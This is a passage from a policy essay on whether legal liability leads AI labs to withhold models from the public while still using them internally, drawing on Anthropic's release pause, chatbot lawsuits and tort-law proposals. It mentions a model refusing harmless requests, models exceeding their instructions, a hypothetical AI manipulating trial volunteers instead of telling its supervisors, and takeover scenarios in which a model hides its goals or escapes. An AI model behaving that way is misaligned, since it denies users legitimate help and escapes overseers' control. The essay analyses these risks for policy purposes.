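Without liability, the gaps between launches might have shrunk even more, because AI development was also speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

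A constant delay would lengthen only one of these gaps. Suppose a lab finishes a model every two months and starts holding each one for an extra month of legal review. The first delayed model would launch three months after the previous one, and later launches would again be two months apart, although every model would reach the public a month late. To detect the delay, outsiders would need to know when each model was finished. Labs seldom publish that information, though Amodei did give a figure of four months for Mythos.

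The November pause is the best evidence of slower releases, because Amodei said it had delayed some launches. But the lab was withholding its strongest models because it lacked safeguards for them, and nothing about the pause indicates that ordinary models were delayed too.

### Evidence of a liability motive

Amodei's essay discusses liability as a matter for Congress. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that new AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that a company should not escape liability merely by complying with the regulation. He also rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. He attributes the release pause to the classifiers and does not cite liability as a reason.

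Amodei endorses a mild standard of liability. He wrote that AI companies should be responsible "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. This is negligence, which American courts would probably apply anyway, so his support for it does Anthropic little harm and might help the company if its rivals are less careful. Still, his support suggests that he was not trying to use the pause to win protection from lawsuits.

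A prospectus is a better place to look for a financial motive, because American companies selling shares must describe the main risks to investors. In Anthropic's filing of 26 October, 93 of the 335 pages covered these risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

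Anthropic said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, NDTV Profit reports. It said it could not guarantee that it would identify every ability it ought to restrict, and warned that people might bypass its classifiers or someone might accidentally switch them off. Besides warning about lawsuits and insurance, the company said extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

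So Anthropic recognised that being sued and being slow could both hurt it. But in the disclosures these outlets report, it does not say that lawsuits might lead it to withhold a model. One passage quoted by Boston 25 News, about what could happen if models developed too fast for adequate safety measures, mentions "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" but not damages.

According to another passage, a serious accident at any lab could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Anthropic cannot avoid that risk by withholding its own models, so it has a reason to want every lab to slow down, as Amodei has been asking.

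The risk factors in a prospectus are weak evidence either way. Lawyers write them broadly, partly to protect the company from investors who might later claim they weren't warned. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Risk factors are also a poor guide to what a company will do next. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, but five weeks later Anthropic announced that it had delayed training without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

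VandeHei and Allen also point out that a public warning can become evidence against a lab in court, which gives labs good reason to keep quiet about a fear of lawsuits. The lack of an admission is therefore only weak evidence against a liability motive.

Sacks and Huang have both spoken openly about liability. Their comments show that well-informed people consider the legal risk serious, but the two work outside the labs and don't decide which models a lab releases.

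### What the lawsuits over chatbots changed

Chatbots are a more direct test, because companies have been sued over them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company announced the same day that it would change its models to show minors less sensitive and suggestive material. It also promised a clearer reminder that the chatbot was not a real person, and a notice to users who had been chatting for an hour. In December, days after two Texas families filed a second lawsuit, it introduced a separate model for teenagers.

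Ten months later, in October 2025, Character.AI went much further and announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats, its main product, by 25 November. Adults kept access to the chats, and the company did not withhold its best model from them. Cutting off minors is a reduction in activity, in Shavell's sense, and it resembles DuPont's decision to stop supplying the customers most likely to lead to lawsuits.

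OpenAI also changed its product. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and a week later the company said it would introduce parental controls within a month. The controls let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and restrict how the chatbot responds. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so.

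In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user seemed to be in acute distress, to its reasoning models. These models take longer to answer and, according to OpenAI, follow safety guidelines more consistently. So OpenAI chose to use a more capable model in the conversations most likely to lead to a lawsuit. It evidently believed that more capable models were less likely to cause the harms in these lawsuits, whereas the argument for withholding assumes that more capable models are more dangerous.

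OpenAI also kept releasing new models. On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more lawsuits against the company over deaths and mental-health crises. It released GPT-5.1 six days later and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI had probably finished most of the work on GPT-5.1 before these lawsuits, so the timing shows only that the lawsuits did not stop the launch.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Liability may have contributed to the decision, since keeping the model available could have led to more claims. But GPT-4o was nearly two years old and newer models had replaced it, so OpenAI gave up very little.

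These companies faced pressure from government as well as from lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its ban. But Character.AI and OpenAI had each made earlier changes within days of being sued, which suggests that the lawsuits also mattered.

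These cases support the view that labs respond to ordinary liability by changing features, safeguards and age limits. They are less informative about catastrophic risks. A lab can restrict teenagers' accounts without much effect on other customers, but it may find it harder to remove a model's ability to hack without making the model worse at programming. If there is no easier fix, withholding the model becomes more attractive.

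### Telling liability apart from other motives

At least five explanations other than liability could account for what the labs did in 2026. Each would also lead a lab to withhold a dangerous model, so the record so far is not enough to fully distinguish them from liability. For each one, the table gives an observation that would favour liability instead.

| Other explanation | What would point to liability instead |
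|---|---|
| Safety policy | The lab resumes release when a new law limits damages, although its safeguards are no better |
| Government pressure | Officials allow the release, but the lab waits until customers agree to cover its legal costs |
| Alignment failures | The lab lets its own staff use the model freely while refusing to sell it |
| Computing limits | The lab has spare capacity but still turns away customers who would pay the full cost |
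| Publicity | The lab withholds the model quietly and takes no credit for it |

Safety policy is the best-supported explanation for the Mythos delay and the November pause. In both cases Anthropic named a particular safeguard, and it released Mythos-class models once the safeguard for them was ready. If it ends the current pause after improving its classifiers, without a change in the law, that will strengthen this explanation.

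But safety policy and liability can also both favor withholding a model. Once a lab's own tests have shown that its classifiers fall short, releasing the model anyway becomes legally much riskier, because victims of a later attack could use the results in court. The lab's lawyers might therefore agree with a decision to stop for safety reasons, even if they had no part in it. To see whether liability mattered by itself, outsiders would need a case where the lawyers objected and the safety team did not.

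Government pressure explains the June restrictions, but Amodei presented the November steps as voluntary. He wants regulators to be able to block models that do not meet safety requirements. A company may volunteer in the hope of shaping such a law, and doing so to keep competitors out would be a different kind of commercial motive. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who objects that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and keep everyone else out.

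Alignment failures explain OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra better than liability does, since OpenAI's tests found that the model went beyond its instructions. Alignment failures may also explain Anthropic's limits on internal use, because a lab worried only about misuse by customers would have little reason to restrict its own employees.

Computing limits are a harder reason to judge. Anthropic is short of capacity, but it paused new releases while it was delaying a big training run, which should have freed some capacity for at least a few weeks. If a chip shortage had been the main problem, Anthropic could have used that capacity to serve a new model at a high price.

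Anthropic's stated strategy depends partly on publicity. Amodei describes it as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic sets an example that rivals feel pressure to follow. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. A pause would serve this purpose only if people heard about it.

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reports, and a few days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic was certainly not trying to withhold the model quietly, and it may have meant the announcement to win back some of these critics.

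Investors may also have rewarded Anthropic for the delays. Its shares rose 15.9%, or $14.57 each, by the close on 30 November, according to WPXI. The offering price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so that gain was worth roughly $260 billion. If only 3% of it was a response to the delays, shareholders gained nearly $8 billion from them. The rough estimate given earlier for six months of public sales of a new model was lower, at about $5.6 billion.

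The rumours about encryption may explain most of the rise, and Anthropic could not have known how the market would react. Some investors may have been pleased because a more cautious company is less likely to face a ruinous lawsuit. If so, liability would have affected the share price, and therefore the rewards for holding a model back, even if no one at Anthropic mentioned liability.

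## Whether withholding reduces harm, and how liability rules could change the incentive

A lab that withholds a model keeps it away from criminals but can still use it internally. Withholding models because of liability would therefore make people safer only if the main danger came from customers' use.

### The argument against delaying release

The AI Futures Notes article on delaying public deployment is mainly about AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes power for its own goals or for a small group of people. It describes a cycle in which a lab uses a new model internally to help build a more capable one, which it then releases. If the more capable model is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the lab uses it to build the next model.

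Testing each model before release may come too late to prevent a takeover, even though the takeover itself would follow a release. A model's goals depend on the earlier model that built it. By the time the lab tests the dangerous one, it may be able to hide its goals, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop its release, or escape. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a model builds a successor with the wrong goals in late 2027. Company and government leaders are deferring to the successor by December, but its descendant does not kill off humanity until 2030.

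The worry about liability depends on three premises:

1. The most dangerous step is using a model internally to build its successor.
2. Liability falls mainly on public release.
3. A lab that withholds a model for fear of lawsuits will keep using it internally at the same pace.

If all three are true, liability widens the internal-public gap without slowing the most dangerous step.

The first premise has well-informed supporters but rests on forecasts. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects AI to start automating AI research and speed up progress within a year or two. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that the chance of an AI takeover would be close to 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress,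 a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but think it less clear how much this would speed up AI or whether it would pose severe risks.

The second premise is wrong about some accidents. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. But building a flawed successor injures nobody at the time, so nobody has a claim until the successor does damage, perhaps years later and on a scale that no lab could pay for. The premise is therefore much stronger for building a successor, the step that AI Futures worries about, than for internal use in general.

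The third premise could fail in either direction. Withholding a model frees computing power. If Anthropic had moved half of the computing power it used to serve customers in the first half of 2026 to training, research and internal use, the computing power for those uses would have risen by up to 20%. But a lab that withholds a model also loses revenue from it, so the lab has less money to train the next one.

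AI Futures Notes also lists the loss of public awareness as a harm of delay. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which is one reason nobody acts effectively. Delay also concentrates power among the people who have access. Outside researchers have to study safety with weaker tools, and others cannot use the best models to help people reason and cooperate. According to AI Futures Notes, giving access to a few chosen partners would miss most of the benefits of wider release.

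The author calls the advice against delaying release tentative and says they could easily change their mind. But in a footnote, they go further and suggest that labs should release models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research before using them for that research.

### The case for delay

Criminals can misuse a model on the day it comes out, whereas a takeover would require several further steps. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. It says the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and that delay is likely to be harmful after that, because public use teaches people about the risks and lets more of them prepare. That reasoning is weakest for a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, because millions of people might die in the event that taught the public about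 the risk.

Delay also gives defenders time. AI Frontiers calls the months between internal use and release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to fix flaws before attackers had a similar one.

Withholding a model also slows rivals, because they cannot distil it or use it for their own research. Dangerous models may therefore arrive later, and the leading lab keeps more time to work on safety. AI Futures Notes describes helping rivals as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model. A lab can instead release the model but block requests for AI research, though this can also stop legitimate work. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, researchers complained that Claude Fable had refused harmless requests, including a question about a published article.

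Finally, delaying release may be a step towards slowing development, which AI Futures Notes describes as very possible. In November Anthropic paused new frontier releases and delayed training its next model. Scripps News reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. A lab worried only about lawsuits over customers' misuse would have had little reason to delay training or adopt the 14-day wait.

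Some people want AI labs to slow releases without slowing development. The Observer opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares the labs with drug companies, which can experiment freely but must test a drug before selling it. The comparison fails in the case AI Futures considers most dangerous, where an unreleased model helps build the next one, because an untested drug cannot help invent another. METR similarly notes that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them.

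Withholding a model also protects the public from criminals only if they cannot steal it. AI Frontiers notes that a foreign government trying to reach the frontier would want to steal the newest internal model, because waiting for its release would leave the government months behind. In 2025 Google said its Gemini 2.5 was aligned with the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers.

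### A model that finds software flaws

The case for delay is strong for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks but released the model only to selected partners, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

The benefit of waiting shrinks with time. If the partners repaired 5% of the remaining flaws each week, they would have repaired 46% after 12 weeks and 71% after 24, so the second 12 weeks would achieve only about half as much as the first. Once criminals had an equally good model from somewhere else, further delay would achieve almost nothing. Mythos was close to that point by October because of the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

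A lab that kept such a model entirely to itself would waste this time. Liability gives the lab some reason to help defenders, because each repair reduces the damage its own model could do after release. But it gives the lab no reason to pay for repairs that only prevent attacks using a rival's model.

AI Futures Notes says it would have been better for Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training, because it judged the risk of a global catastrophe from such models to be low. But a model can help criminals do billions of dollars of damage without causing a global catastrophe. For a model whose main danger is ordinary cyberattacks, delaying release by some months while giving defenders early access probably reduces harm, and liability gives the lab roughly the right incentive.

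### A model that can automate AI research

Delay looks much worse for a model that can do AI research. *Model access for third-parties* shows how a fixed delay could become more important, using an AI Futures Project forecast of how many times faster software research would go with AI's help.

| Date | With the best internal model | With a model 3 months older | With a model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
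| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

A three-month delay in June 2028 would leave outsiders only somewhat slower than the lab, but the same delay less than a year later would leave them 20 times slower. According to the essay, these figures probably overstate the gap, because outside groups would do kinds of work that AI speeds up less. The forecast is also highly speculative.

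Delaying this model's release would not delay its most dangerous use, which begins when the lab's own researchers start working with it. Delay would still keep the model from rivals, who might be more careless. So delay reduces the danger only if the leading lab uses the extra time to be careful. Liability for customers' misuse gives the lab no reason to do so. Public release also carries a serious danger, since it could help every lab race faster.

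The same model can be good at both hacking and research. AI Futures Notes says that Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February, so a delay justified by the model's hacking skills also gave the company months of exclusive use for research. A lab can narrow the gap between its own access and the public's by releasing the model with its hacking abilities restricted, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

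### Equal liability for internal use

Negligence law already covers internal use, but product liability mostly does not, and victims may never learn which lab harmed them. One way to remove the bias toward keeping models internal is to apply the same strict liability rule to internal use and release. Weil proposes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as an abnormally dangerous activity. A lab would then be strictly liable for harm caused by training and using such systems, as well as by selling them.

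Equal liability would change how the lab uses the model internally, but it would not directly make release more attractive, because the lab bears the cost of internal accidents whether or not it releases the model. Suppose using a model to build its successor is worth $6 billion, and the lab now expects to pay $1 billion for accidents. If the new rule raised that expected payment to $5 billion, the lab would carry on, but at $7 billion it would postpone the work until it could do it more safely. Equal liability would also make it less profitable to move computing power from customers to risky internal research, which would slightly favour release.

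Weil accepts that strict liability may lead a lab to withhold a model, and thinks withholding may be the responsible choice until safeguards improve. He responds to the objection that strict liability would hold back innovation by arguing that labs and their customers should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace as long as the benefits clearly exceed the expected harm.

He also recognises that liability has limits. Labs in a winner-take-all race may take risks they would otherwise avoid. They will also spend too little on alignment research, because much of the benefit goes to others. Strict rules could drive developers abroad, where victims might find it hard to collect damages. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but argues that it is not enough on its own, because the incentives it creates are not aligned with safety.

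Regulation can slow internal use even when the lab expects to pay nothing. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new frontier model to research its successors' capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also wants labs to assess a model's risks before training it and again before using it internally. Much current regulatory effort still concerns release. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release.

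### Damages for near misses

Equal liability does little about disasters too large for any lab to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He therefore wants courts to make a lab pay earlier, when its model causes a smaller harm that reveals a much larger risk.

Weil gives the example of a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers and, instead of telling its supervisors, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them. Weil would add punitive damages because the system deceived people in ways that neither its maker nor its user intended, and because a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

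The extra payment depends on how often near misses happen. If a disaster would cost H and there are n near misses for each disaster, the lab must pay H ÷ n per near miss to cover the expected harm. For a $16 trillion disaster, that is $16 billion if there are 1,000 near misses, assuming courts catch every near miss. If there are only 10, it is $1.6 trillion, more than three times what the lab in the earlier examples could pay. Weil uses the same two ratios to explain when his proposal would work. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with drugs.

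Weil's proposal could cover internal use, because it would hold labs liable for deciding to train a system as well as for deploying it. The Hugging Face break-in is a possible case. Christiano says it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, although the agents did not see humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. If a court agreed, it could order damages far above the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems. But Hugging Face would first need a valid claim, which is doubtful if its losses were purely financial.

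Near-miss damages could also increase the bias towards internal use, because millions of customers will have more near misses than a few thousand employees. Suppose a model would cause ten near misses among customers and one inside the lab, and the lab had to pay $5 billion for each. The lab could save $50 billion by withholding the model, even if the internal near miss revealed a much greater danger than the other ten. Courts would have to award higher damages for the internal near miss to remove the bias.

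In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged a related problem, that labs might eliminate the near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would base the extra payment for a small harm heavily on how far preventing it would also reduce the large one. For instance, a lab can prevent some injuries by making a chatbot refuse medical questions, but this does nothing to prevent a takeover. Labs should therefore pay little or nothing extra for those injuries, but might pay a great deal extra for deception by an AI research agent.

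*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that courts could do this well. Such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Small accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and juries would have to estimate the connection between the two. Labs would learn little from the resulting awards about which precautions to take. The paper instead recommends government insurance with prices based on risk, which it argues would give clearer signals and lead to less litigation. Such a scheme would not reduce the bias towards internal use unless its prices also reflected the risks of models that labs never release.

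Weil would also require labs to carry liability insurance. An announcement for his February talk (Harvard College, 2026) describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If the requirement applied as soon as a lab had such a model, the lab could not avoid it by not selling the model.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would give liability a smaller role. They think it should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024) replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

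### Disclosure of internal models

A lab can expect to pay little in liability for using its models internally, partly because outsiders know so little about that use. If the lab had to disclose its strongest internal models and any accidents, victims could more easily identify who harmed them, so the lab would expect to pay more for careless internal use. Disclosure would also give the public some of the awareness that AI Futures wants from release, without giving criminals the model.

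California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but victims cannot sue a developer for breaking this law, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about equal to Anthropic's revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

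Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers. It argues that labs can share this information without making models like Mythos widely available.

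Disclosing details of a new model could also help rivals learn which methods work and help spies learn what to steal. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that labs give the US government more information while keeping it from competitors and foreign states. News of a strong internal model might also make other labs hurry. Because a report can become evidence in court, heavier liability gives a lab more reason to write vaguely or avoid looking for problems. A rule that specified which tests to run would give labs less room to do either.

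### Outside access to internal models

Outside researchers can find problems that a company's own report would miss. *Model access for third-parties* proposes giving safety researchers, auditors and similar groups roughly the same access to the best models as employees have. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind internal ones, and suggests that equal access might help outside safety groups more than a tenfold increase in staff.

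On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to some unreleased models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

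Giving assessors access to a lab's internal work makes it harder for the lab to ignore a danger there. If an assessor warns of a problem and the lab carries on, anyone later harmed by it would have strong evidence of negligence. Because such warnings could be used against it, the lab has a reason to restrict voluntary access, so liability may work better alongside a legal duty to admit assessors.

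A proposal called internal model transparency, which has circulated in online forums, would also require a lab to offer a model to researchers at other labs once it began using the model internally. A better research model would then give its owner less of an advantage, so each lab would have less reason to race to build one.

This rule would favour release more directly than equal liability would. Suppose public release would earn $13 billion but give rivals $3 billion of value. In the earlier example of a very large disaster, the lab would withhold the model if the chance of disaster exceeded 4%. If rivals already had access, withholding would no longer protect that $3 billion, and the threshold would rise to 5.2%.

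The proposal's supporters admit that it could speed up AI development at first, because labs that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. A lab might also offer rivals a deliberately weakened version of its model or charge an absurdly high price. If the rule applied only in the United States, Chinese labs could keep automating their research without sharing anything. The public would still not have the model, so the rule would reduce the concentration of power less than the public release that AI Futures prefers.
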